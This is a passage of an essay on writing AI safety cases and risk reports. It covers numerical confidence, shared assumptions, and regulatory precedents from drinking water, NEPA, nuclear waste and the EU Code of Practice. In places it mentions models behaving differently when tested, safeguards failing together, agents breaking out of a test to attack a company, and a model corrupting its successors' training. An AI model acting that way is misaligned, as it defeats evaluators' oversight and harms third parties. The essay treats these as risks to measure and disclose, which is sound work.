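The executives and officials who decide whether to release a system often lack the technical background to follow a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a short explanation and a one-page diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. Agreement should count as high only if it includes reviewers with different incentives, such as a regulator. The numerical confidence in their mock-up is low, which they think should prompt readers to ask questions.

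They would also have the evaluator sign a statement explaining why the judgement is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" need a definition, for example a stated chance of losing more than a stated sum. Risks should be stated as the chance of harm, because people are more likely to accept a risk described as "90% safe" than one described as a "10% chance of harm". Someone other than the designers should test the diagram on its intended readers. Barrett and colleagues haven't reported such a test of their own design.

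A developer can also choose a claim that is easier to support. Confidence in "The system poses no cyber risk" will be low because the claim is so strong. The developer may be able to support a weaker claim with much more confidence, such as "The chance of cyber misuse causing over $1 billion in damage this year is at most 1%." When the aim is to establish a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to include it in the claim, because the developer then has to argue for that specific number.

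### Whether to put a number on confidence

Many specialists distrust numerical confidence in safety cases. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined the proposed methods for quantifying this confidence and found that some could give implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that supporters usually illustrated the methods with examples and rarely tested them by experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

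*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could represent qualitative evidence. It is also hard to know how much to trust the confidence figure itself, which can lead to an endless series of assessments of assessments. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to make the inputs more natural by letting assessors use vague terms, which software represents as overlapping ranges. That may help people express a judgement, but it doesn't show whether the judgement is right.

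Bloomfield and Rushby first replied that the criticism did not apply to their method because it was cautious and used only on arguments that had already passed a logic check. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts for general use, because both calculations give very low figures for the top-level claim and take little account of how the argument works.

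The old calculations also gave thorough cases lower scores than careless ones, because every explicit assumption lowered the result. If Barrett and colleagues had left out their four side-claims, the fragment's confidence would have risen from 17% to 43% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8), even though the developer would have been no better able to respond to an attack.

The new method combines confidence in sub-claims according to why the argument has several of them. If they cover separate hazards, it averages the confidence in each, weighted by how much each hazard matters. If they independently support one claim, it multiplies the doubts together. For example, if tests give 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1), so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older calculations for cases where every step has to succeed, such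 as Barrett and colleagues' fragment, so the trial's discouraging result still stands.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the result in one of their own examples seems too low. If the company is only 90% sure that the tests and the code analysis are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the tests alone. If independence is the only doubt, the company can still rely on its tests when the two aren't independent enough, so a better figure would be about 99% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%).

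Even a method with no counterexamples would need to be validated by checking whether claims rated at 99% turn out to be true more often than claims rated at 90%. For AI safety cases, there are hardly any outcomes to check.

Leaving numbers out can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. These numbers are most defensible when used to compare versions of an argument and find its weak points, as Barrett and colleagues also recommend. A developer that publishes an overall figure should call it a judgement and show how it changes under other assumptions.

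### When claims share an assumption

The most important of those other assumptions is usually independence. As with the steps in a risk model, doubts about different claims may have a common source. Barrett and colleagues note that the three steps in their fragment could depend on the same budget and team. For AI systems, most of a safety case may depend on a single assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

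Multiplying can then mislead in either direction. Suppose a case has three claims, each with 90% confidence. The table shows the overall confidence if the case needs all three claims, and if any one is enough.

| What the case needs | Doubts independent | One shared doubt | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 73% | 90% | 70% to 90% |
| At least one claim true | 99.9% | 90% | 90% to 100% |

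If the case needs all three claims, assuming independence can make it look weaker than it is. The assumption is more dangerous when safeguards serve as backups for each other, because it can make the case look stronger than it is. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of being useless, independence implies only a 0.1% chance that all of them are. But if each one is useless only when the model recognises tests, they all fail together, and the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. Even if just 2 points of each 10% come from that shared cause, the chance that all three are useless is about 2%.

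This also limits how much a second argument can reduce the risk in Ord and colleagues' formula. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of a flaw and are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a shared assumption, the chance is about 2.1%, so the second argument removes a little over half of the risk instead of 95%. A developer in that position would do better to test the shared assumption than to write a third argument that relies on it.

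### The criticism from established safety practice

A careful calculation can't make up for a poor argument, and Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases often neglect the work that should come before the argument. In established practice, engineers identify the hazards, assess and control each one, and decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety case then explains and justifies that work. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't justify safety cases by pointing to other industries while leaving out those industries' methods.

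Feakins and colleagues oppose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because choices at one stage affect the risks at another. They also dispute the idea that arguments about a company's safety culture suit only less capable systems, since a powerful system that nobody fully understands may need a careful organisation even more. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is supposed to involve gathering evidence throughout development.

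Their criticism is strongest where following it would change the terms of the sound-or-flawed formula. A company that looks for hazards during design can find mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and can add protections that limit the harm if its safety argument is wrong. But established practice hasn't prevented serious errors in aviation or nuclear power, where engineers usually understand their systems better than AI developers understand theirs. Adopting that practice would probably reduce the chance of a flaw, but developers would still have to report the chance that remained.

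Outside critics can reduce it further. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a trial, where the defence argues one side and the court relies on a prosecutor to argue the other. They describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. They recommend that challengers from outside the company help search for defeaters.

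### What the case should disclose

Readers can't check every step of a safety case, so the developer should tell them where it is most likely to fail by naming the weakest claims, the assumptions that several claims share, and any unresolved defeaters. It should also say who looked for defeaters. If an unresolved defeater could overturn the top-level claim, the developer should say that the case doesn't yet support that claim, even if it decides to release the system.

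Suppose the coding-agent company sees a 5% chance that its permission check has a serious gap, which would raise the rate of losses from 1 to 100 per million tasks. The expected number of losses is then about 12 a year (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200) instead of 2. It could write:

"If our argument is sound, we expect about 2 major data losses a year. Allowing for a 5% chance that it is seriously flawed, we expect about 12. Our weakest claim is that the permission check covers every way of deleting data. This claim and our test results depend on the agent behaving the same outside tests, so both could be wrong for the same reason. Outside reviewers found two ways around the check. We have closed one and are still investigating the other, and until we finish, our case doesn't establish that the agent is safe enough for databases without backups."

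## What environmental and safety regulators require of uncertain predictions

For more than fifty years, governments have required their own agencies and some private companies to predict rare or distant harms. Lawmakers, regulators and judges have therefore had to decide how much uncertainty an author must disclose, and what to do when nobody can estimate the risk. Their rules cover hazards such as contaminated water, buried nuclear waste and the extinction of whales. None of these rules governs an AI company's system card or safety case, so any lessons for AI are drawn by analogy.

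### The contents of a drinking-water risk document

One of the clearest lists of what a risk document must contain is in the US Safe Drinking Water Act, under the heading *National drinking water regulations* in the U.S. Code. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates a contaminant, it must publish a supporting document that specifies, "to the extent practicable":

- each population that an estimate of health effects covers
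- the expected risk or central estimate of risk for those populations
- each appropriate upper-bound or lower-bound estimate
- each significant uncertainty the EPA found, and studies that would help to resolve it
- the peer-reviewed studies it knows of that support an estimate, bear directly on it or fail to support it, and how it reconciled conflicting data

Naming the populations prevents an average from hiding a group at much higher risk. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress tells the EPA to consider infants, pregnant women and people with serious illnesses. An average would also hide a high-risk group at the coding-agent company if half of its 2 expected losses a year fell on the 40 of its 4,000 customers who keep no backups. The average customer's chance of a loss would be 1 in 2,000 a year, but it would be 1 in 40 for those 40 customers and about 1 in 4,000 for everyone else.

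The EPA has to give a central estimate as well as bounds, so readers can see both what it expects and how wrong it might be. The wording leaves the choice of average open, because an "expected risk" is normally a mean, while a "central estimate" could be a median. The two can be far apart for rare disasters, as in the earlier model of attacks using the coding agent. An AI developer that borrows this list should say which average it is reporting.

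The duty to name useful studies would be the easiest for AI developers to adopt. From a statement such as "we are uncertain about evaluation awareness", readers learn only that a problem exists. If the developer also names the experiment that would reduce the uncertainty, readers can see whether it has a plan and check in the next edition whether it ran the experiment. The table shows how the coding-agent company might cover the whole list.

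| Duty in the Act | Possible wording for the coding agent (by analogy) |
|---|---|
| Populations | All customers, with a separate estimate for those without backups |
| Central estimate | A mean of about 12 major losses a year, allowing for a 5% chance that our safety argument is seriously flawed |
| Bounds | Up to 2,000 losses a year at 95% confidence from our test alone; the test gives no lower bound above zero |
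| Uncertainty and study | We don't know whether the agent behaves the same outside tests; we will compare its test runs with logs of real work |
| Evidence for and against | For: 3,000 clean tasks. Against: outside reviewers found two ways around the permission check |

If Anthropic had presented its February 2026 rating for automated research in this form, it would have had to put a figure on "very low". It would also have had to report, as evidence that failed to support the rating, that five of its 16 surveyed staff first gave a different answer from the one it relied on. Staff answers aren't peer-reviewed studies, so this example applies the purpose of the duty rather than its exact terms.

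### When information is missing

The drinking-water list is written for cases where the EPA has enough evidence to make an estimate. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, federal agencies faced the harder problem of what to write when they lacked that evidence. NEPA requires them to publish a statement of environmental effects before a major action, such as building a dam or licensing a reactor. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) wrote the regulations for preparing these statements.

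Under an early version, an agency that went ahead despite important gaps in its knowledge had to analyse the worst case and indicate how probable it was. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) rescinded that duty and put a new rule in its place, 40 CFR 1502.22. As the Department of Energy's *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking* (2018) summarises it, agencies had to disclose that information was missing and obtain it if the overall costs weren't exorbitant. An agency that couldn't obtain the information had to include four things in its statement:

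1. that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. why it mattered for judging significant harm
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence that did exist
4. the agency's own evaluation, using methods that scientists generally accept

Agencies also had to consider "reasonably foreseeable" harms, which CEQ defined to include catastrophic harms of low probability. This applied only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not pure conjecture, and stayed within the "rule of reason", a standard under which courts expect a sensible discussion but not an exhaustive one. FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* shows the clause still in force in January 2025, by then renumbered 1502.21.

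So an agency couldn't leave out a disaster merely because it was improbable, but opponents couldn't make it analyse every disaster they could imagine. The duty to analyse the worst case had no such limit, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune.

The four-part format would suit the doubts that AI developers find hardest to quantify. With invented trial results, the coding-agent company could write:

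"We don't know how often our agent recognises that it is being tested. This matters because our test bounds its behaviour in real use only if it behaves the same in both. It mentioned being tested in 4% of our trial runs, but it probably recognised the test more often than that. If the true share is between 4% and 50%, and we discard those runs, the 95% upper limit from our 3,000 clean tasks is between 0.10% and 0.20%."

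Knowing how much work it would take to reduce an uncertainty is just as useful. Developers rarely explain whether they could have reduced the uncertainties they report. A reader who sees only "substantial uncertainty" can't tell whether nobody knows how to close the gap or whether two months of work by outside testers would close it.

The evidence conditions would be harder to apply to AI. A scenario in which agents break out of a test and attack an outside company would easily meet them, because OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. But the evidence for a scenario in which a model quietly corrupts its successors' training over several years consists of experiments and argument, and people would disagree about whether that is credible evidence or conjecture. The worst harms from a new technology may also be those with the least evidence so far. A developer that excludes a scenario for lack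 of credible evidence should therefore name it and say what evidence would make it reconsider.

#### The withdrawal of the rule

Section 1502.22 is no longer current law. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) rescinded all its NEPA regulations in an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April 2025. CEQ (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January 2026 in a final rule with the same title. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), CEQ concluded that it had no authority to issue regulations that bind other agencies. That reason applies to every rule CEQ had made, so it implies no judgement on the merits of the rule about missing information.

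NEPA still applies, but each agency now has to write its own procedures, according to CEQ's *Agency NEPA Implementation Guidance*. In September 2025, CEQ issued guidance and a template for those procedures. *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes the guidance as nonbinding and notes that it tells agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand". The Department of the Interior (2026) has moved most of its procedures from the Code of Federal Regulations to a handbook that covers only its internal processes.

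The duty to discuss an improbable catastrophe may therefore vary by agency. Disclosure by AI developers could vary in a similar way under voluntary policies, because each company writes its own and can change it. A shared rule lets readers notice when an agency or developer has left something out.

#### The European duty to state uncertainties

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment (2011/92/EU, amended in 2014) covers a situation closer to an AI company's in one respect: the company that wants to build a motorway or power station writes the report, and a public authority examines it before deciding whether to approve the project. The report must describe the forecasting methods or evidence, any difficulties such as technical deficiencies or lack of knowledge, and "the main uncertainties involved".

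This requirement is modest. Under the directive, the company doesn't have to give a probability or a range, and it makes the initial choice of which uncertainties are the main ones. But it must explain how it reached its forecast, and many AI risk labels come with no such explanation. Under a similar rule, a developer that rates a risk "low" would have to say whether the rating came from a calculation, a staff survey or a discussion among executives.

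### A zero that survived in court

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived nuclear waste, once sealed in a salt repository, would release nothing into the environment, although no such repository existed. An appeals court struck the assumption down because the uncertainty about it could never affect a decision on any plant. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The ruling seems at first to support developers who hope that disclosing their uncertainty is enough to justify an optimistic assumption.

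The NRC had acknowledged that releases might not be zero, because water could get into the repository after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and carry radioactive material out. It called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable". Its staff had published estimates that a meteor big enough to damage the repository would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a fault would cut through one possible site once in 25 billion years. The staff had also modelled what would happen if water did get in, and found the consequences insignificant.

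The Court concluded that the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty as NEPA required. It also had to decide whether zero was a reasonable choice, and it gave three further reasons for finding that it was.

The Court's first reason was that the NRC used the assumption only for decisions on individual plants, while separate programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste. Second, the zero was a single entry in a table that the NRC had made pessimistic overall. For example, the table assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the Court said judges should defer most to an expert agency when it makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

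An AI developer couldn't easily rely on any of these. The NRC's assumption helped with narrow decisions, but developers usually use "very low" to describe the overall danger from a threat. Deference to an expert agency is also hard to extend to a company rating its own product.

Overestimating one risk can make up for omitting another only if the two are measured in units of comparable harm and someone adds them up. Suppose a table overstates one kind of release by 50 units and leaves out another kind that is expected to be 5 units. The total is still too high by 45, so the omission doesn't make the table look too safe. But if a developer overestimates how much its model helps criminals, that doesn't account for sabotage by the model, because readers will use the two ratings separately.

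Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, accepted that the table was very unlikely to affect any single licence. But he thought the NRC should ask directly whether to license any reactors at all while the waste problem was unsolved, instead of hiding a "yes" behind a table of numbers. The NRC had opened a separate proceeding on that question. AI companies can leave the larger question unasked in the same way when they argue about marginal risk.

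The appeals court in this case also said that an agency must do more than scatter its evaluation among various public documents. The Supreme Court declined to strike the rule down on this ground, but agreed that a statement people can understand without extensive cross-reference has value. A developer that puts a label in a system card and leaves the doubts to a risk report, a policy and an appendix would be scattering its evaluation in the same way. By analogy, the largest uncertainty belongs next to the label.

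### Best estimate or benefit of the doubt

The NRC chose an optimistic value for one line and pessimistic values for others. Some authors instead choose the pessimistic value every time, hoping to be safe. The D.C. Circuit's *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) shows how this can go wrong.

Only about 368 North Atlantic right whales remained, and many had died after getting tangled in fishing gear. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fisheries Service had to determine whether federally licensed fishing was "not likely" to jeopardise the species. Its data were poor. Between 2010 and 2018, it could trace just two deaths or serious injuries to American gear. It couldn't link most known entanglements to any country, and it believed most whale deaths went unseen.

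The Service generally chose whichever value implied more risk, to give the whale "the benefit of the doubt". It attributed half the deaths of unknown origin and half the unseen deaths to the United States. From this it estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It also projected the population over fifty years using worst-case values and admitted that the results "very likely" overestimated the chance of decline.

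The D.C. Circuit held that the Service had broken the law by slanting its judgement. Congress had asked for an empirical judgement of what was "likely", which means more likely than not. The court contrasted this with the Clean Air Act, in which Congress expressly tells the EPA to allow "an adequate margin of safety". It also observed that regulation has worst cases too, since closing a fishery could destroy thousands of jobs.

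The Service argued that its conclusion could stand without the pessimism. The court disagreed, because the pessimism had affected every assumption and nobody could know what the Service would have concluded without it. Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low due to increased uncertainty" creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because readers can't tell from it what the company's best estimate was.

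#### How cautious assumptions add up

Choosing a cautious value at each step can make the total far more cautious than any single step. Suppose the coding-agent company multiplies three uncertain numbers to estimate its losses. For each, it is 95% sure that the true value is less than three times its median estimate. If it uses that upper value for all three, the result is 27 times its median estimate of the loss. If the errors are independent, the chance that the true loss is higher is only about 1 in 450. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 1 in 20. A reader told only that the company "used conservative assumptions" can't tell which of these applies.

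The company should combine the full ranges, then report a high value from the combined result. If the errors are independent, the 95% upper value is about 6.7 times the median instead of 27 times.

A best estimate, though, also accounts for cases that nobody confirmed. The court called the 46 deaths a "staggering departure" from the two documented ones, but those two were only the deaths that someone had both seen and traced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searchers find ten dead whales and trace two to American gear and three to Canadian gear. If the other five divide in the same proportion, four of the ten deaths are American. If searchers find only half of all dead whales, the best estimate is eight. AI developers who count known incidents also have to correct for incidents that nobody noticed and incidents whose cause nobody established.

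The court's rule for effects that can't be predicted would also be dangerous to copy. The court said that if the Service can't make any reasoned prediction about an effect, it must disregard that effect, because its own regulations count only effects that are reasonably certain. That may make sense for an agency that can shut down an industry, but an AI risk report that followed the rule would treat a risk of unknown likelihood as zero. CEQ's old rule on missing information is the better model, because it required authors to describe a gap and evaluate it as well as they could.

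#### The precautionary reply

Supporters of precaution think that ignorance calls for more protection. *The influence of incomplete or unavailable information on environmental impact assessment* states the usual form of this principle, that people should take greater care when they poorly understand an action's possible effects. It also describes how American courts make agencies take a "hard look" at those effects. *Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, argues that the whale judgment restricts the protection of endangered species and prevents the Service from using "predictive models for assessment of jeopardy".

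That reading of the judgment seems too broad. The court expected the Service to keep making predictions, told it to resolve or describe uncertainty using accepted scientific techniques, and promised to defer to the results. But the precautionary side has a strong argument about when to act. The Service estimated that its first new rule would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years. If the survival of the species were worth $10 billion, a figure invented for this example, cutting the chance of extinction by just 0.9 percentage points would justify spending $90 million. Requiring a greater than 50% chance of harm before acting would therefore be a mistake.

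This argument supports acting at a lower probability, which lawmakers or executives can set openly without anyone exaggerating the estimate. An AI developer could likewise write, "Our best estimate is a 1% chance of serious harm, and we will not release a model above 0.5%." Readers can then dispute the company's caution (the 0.5%) separately from its knowledge of the risk (the 1%).

The EPA often builds caution into a published value in a way that readers can see. In a definition quoted by the National Academies, it describes a reference dose as an estimate, "with uncertainty spanning perhaps an order of magnitude", of the daily amount of a chemical that is likely to be safe over a lifetime, including for sensitive groups. Readers therefore know that the value is protective and roughly how imprecise it is. But the dose isn't a probability, so someone who consumes twice as much can't use it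 to work out their chance of illness. Similarly, an AI capability threshold can be a sensible trigger for safeguards without showing how likely harm is above it.

#### The "Gold Standard Science" order

In May 2025, President Trump extended the preference for best estimates to the whole executive branch through Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), which cites the whale case. The order requires federal employees to document uncertainties, "including how uncertainty propagates throughout any models" they use. They must also communicate the degree of uncertainty and be open about how likely their assumptions are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or such assumptions and scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action.

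In *Fool’s Gold*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Ellickson (2025) calls the order a bad-faith attack on science and objects to its opening claims. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, disputes the claim that public confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025). It agrees that trust was lower than before the pandemic but says it had recently risen.

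These objections concern the order's motives and premises, but its instructions on disclosure are good. An AI developer that followed them would publish a better risk report than any described so far. The restriction on precaution is more troubling. Nearly every catastrophe worth planning for is "highly unlikely", and the order doesn't define "overly precautionary", so an official who disliked a well-supported upper bound could use either phrase to exclude it. The head of each agency chooses a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, and the order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

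By analogy, an AI developer's policy should let authors include unlikely scenarios but restrict how they describe them. A scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance is useful as long as the author gives the probability and doesn't present the scenario as a forecast, which would mislead readers.

### Limits written as probabilities

Most of the rules covered so far specify what authors must disclose. The EPA's rules for burying certain long-lived nuclear waste (Code of Federal Regulations, title 40, parts 191 and 194) also limit how large the risk can be. Part 191 sets the general standard, and part 194 applies it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico.

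The EPA limits the total radioactive material that may escape from a repository over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding that limit must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be less than 1 in 1,000. Setting probability limits at two severities restricts the chance of a very large release, which could be unacceptably high even if the average release were low.

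A company could set similar limits for the coding agent, such as a chance below 1 in 10 of losing over $10 million in a year and a chance below 1 in 1,000 of losing over $100 million. In the earlier example, the agent causes an average of 2 losses a year, and 99 in 100 losses cost $1.5 million while the other costs $150 million. The chance of losing over $10 million in a year is then about 2%, well within the limit, but the chance of losing over $100 million is also about 2%, which is 20 times the limit. The company would know that it had to prevent the rare large losses, even if doing so didn't reduce the common small ones.

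Under part 191, the EPA requires a "reasonable expectation", based on the record, that a repository will meet its limits. It doesn't require proof in the ordinary sense, because nobody can prove what a site will do over 10,000 years. The applicant has to simulate the site many times. Each simulation uses one set of values for the uncertain properties, such as how easily water moves through the rock, and produces a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of release. Under part 194, the applicant must show with 95% statistical confidence that the *mean* of these curves meets both limits.

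The 95% covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations. It does not mean 95% confidence that the site is safe enough. Suppose that 90% of the sets of values imply a 1% chance of exceeding the first limit, and the other 10% imply a 60% chance. The mean is 6.9%, which meets the 1 in 10 requirement, even though there is a 10% chance that the site is more likely than not to have a release over the limit. With 50 simulations, the upper confidence limit on the mean would typically be about 11%, so the applicant would fail. With 400, it would be about 8%, so the applicant would pass without learning anything new about the rock.

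The EPA requires the applicant to display the full range of curves, which makes the mean less likely to mislead. An AI developer that combines several risk models could likewise publish each model's result beside the mean.

Part 194 also has rules for expert judgement that are relevant to staff surveys. Applicants can't substitute judgement for data they could reasonably collect. People on the team that requests or will use a judgement can't serve as the experts, and neither can their supervisors or the people they supervise. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could hardly have based its February rating on a survey of 16 of its own staff. AI developers may have few qualified outsiders to ask, especially about unreleased models, but they could at least include some and report their answers separately.

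The comparison with nuclear waste is limited because AI systems are harder to predict. Engineers can measure a salt bed that has hardly changed in millions of years, and they know the physics of water and radioactive decay. Nobody has an equivalent model of how an AI system's goals or its users' behaviour will change in the next six months. A probability limit can still state what risk a developer will tolerate, but a claim to have met it would need much weaker wording than the same claim about a waste repository.

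### Different treatment for different uncertainties

A developer that can't trust its overall risk estimate can still check whether the uncertainty would change the decision. The NRC takes this approach in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in the risk assessments that nuclear plants use to support regulatory decisions. The guidance distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty and treats each differently.

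Parameter uncertainty, which includes statistical uncertainty, is doubt about the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each number a probability distribution, combine the distributions by simulation and compare the resulting mean with the NRC's acceptance guidelines. If they estimate the failure rates of two identical pumps from the same data, they must use the same sampled value for both in each simulation run, because an error in the data would affect both.

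Analysts deal with model uncertainty by looking for assumptions that could change the decision. They replace each one with a reasonable alternative and run the assessment again. If the result stays within the guidelines, the uncertainty matters little for that decision, even if scientists still disagree about the assumption. Otherwise, the plant's operator has to justify the assumption or rely on it less.

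Suppose the coding-agent company has decided to tolerate at most 20 major losses a year. Its model predicts 2, and varying the estimate of how many tasks customers give the agent changes this to between 1 and 4. If the permission check has a serious gap, the model predicts 200. The company should therefore spend its time on the permission check. It could publish the result in one sentence: "Our decision depends on the permission check having no serious gap, but not on our estimate of use."

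Some of the omissions that cause completeness uncertainty are deliberate. If a plant's model leaves out earthquakes, for instance, the operator can add them, show with a simple, cautious calculation that the risk from them is too small to matter, or limit its request to a change that earthquakes don't affect. Calculations can't account for hazards that nobody has thought of, so for those the NRC relies on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing.

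AI developers could limit the request more often. If the coding-agent company hasn't studied databases without backups, it can keep the agent away from them and make a narrower claim that its evidence supports, covering only databases with backups. Workable limits are harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot because its users can ask for almost anything.

Engineers have estimated many of the failure rates in reactor models from decades of operation, but under the guidance the final number still isn't sufficient by itself. An AI developer with far less data can trust its final number less, so it has more reason to test its assumptions one at a time.

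### What AI documents can borrow

Developers could adopt most of the disclosure duties now, because they don't require failure records or a court. Even an author who can't estimate a risk can say who would bear it, what information is missing and which study would help. The phrase "to the extent practicable" is a weakness, since a developer could decide that very little is practicable. A version for AI should require authors to explain each item they leave out.

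The enforcement of these rules is much harder to copy for AI. Most of the rules bind public agencies, which have to compile a record that others can examine. In the nuclear-waste case, that record included over 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, 1,200 pages of hearings and three staff studies. In the whale case, the judges could quote the Service's admission that its projections were very likely too pessimistic. People harmed by either decision could sue. Readers of an AI developer's risk report usually have only the report, and perhaps a review by an outside body that the developer chose.

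Outside reviewers could still use the judges' questions. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the NRC had considered the relevant factors and drawn a rational connection between the facts and its choice, not whether the Court would have made the same choice. The D.C. Circuit also applied the principle that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic accepted the "very low" risk rating but found the report's own evidence insufficient. Under these tests, a judge reviewing an agency's decision would have sent it back for that reason, even if the conclusion was probably right. That would be too strict as the only test of an AI risk rating, because readers also want to know whether the danger is real. Reviewers should therefore give two verdicts, one on whether the rating is right and one on whether the developer's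 published reasons support it.

Regulators also had thresholds to compare their predictions with. The threshold was "likely" in the whale case, and the waste rules set limits of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether an uncertain estimate is good enough, because the same range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would satisfy one limit and fail another. Where the law doesn't set a threshold, an AI developer has to set its own, and should publish it before knowing the estimate.

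## What AI laws require, and when a risk statement misleads

The European Union and three American states now have rules specifically for developers of the most capable AI models. All of them require large developers to assess and report on the risk of catastrophe, but developers can express the result almost however they like. A rating of "very low" with no further detail would probably satisfy most of these rules. However, some of them also forbid misleading statements about risk, and a statement can mislead even if its author believes it.

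### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out one voluntary way to do this. Developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, though this isn't conclusive evidence. Other developers have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

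Under that chapter, signatories must describe how each systemic risk could lead to harm, model it, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The examples are a label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Signatories may therefore use a label like Anthropic's "very low" as an estimate.

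That choice could be narrowed by the code's requirement that signatories use estimation methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these developers, could argue that a label without a number no longer qualifies because numerical risk models now exist. But a developer who uses such a label seems to have the better argument for now, because the code itself gives labels without numbers as examples, and the researchers who built the numerical models of cyberattacks advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

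Signatories account for uncertainty mainly through the safety margin. They must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and leave a margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model's capabilities improving after the assessment, for safeguards failing, and for weaknesses in the assessment itself. It also has to take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

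Suppose a developer sets a tier's threshold at 50% of a set of hacking tasks solved, and its new model solves 40%. After each of its last four assessments, outside testers got scores 5 to 15 points higher than the developer had. Adding a 15-point margin would put the new model at 55%, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier.

The developer must give details of its margins in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It should report the measured 40% next to the 55%, and explain that the 15-point margin comes from the largest of four past errors.

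The Model Report must also contain the risk estimates and the reasons for them, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories must explain their uncertainties about how people will use the model and list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for going ahead would no longer hold. This list is especially useful because readers can check whether those conditions are met. For example, if the justification fails when the model recognises tests, readers can look for evidence that it recognises them.

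The most explicit duty to state uncertainty applies to forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must give reasons for it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". For example, a developer could write (with invented numbers): "We see a 20% chance of reaching the next cyber tier by June 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. This assumes that we double our training budget each year."

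Oddly, the code calls for uncertainty more directly here than in the estimate of harm itself. But these forecasts have an advantage over estimates of catastrophe because the developer will soon find out whether they were right. After several of them, the AI Office would have some evidence of how well the developer's staff judge probabilities.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories only have to publish summaries as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A developer could explain its doubts to the AI Office but publish only the label.

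### California, New York and Illinois

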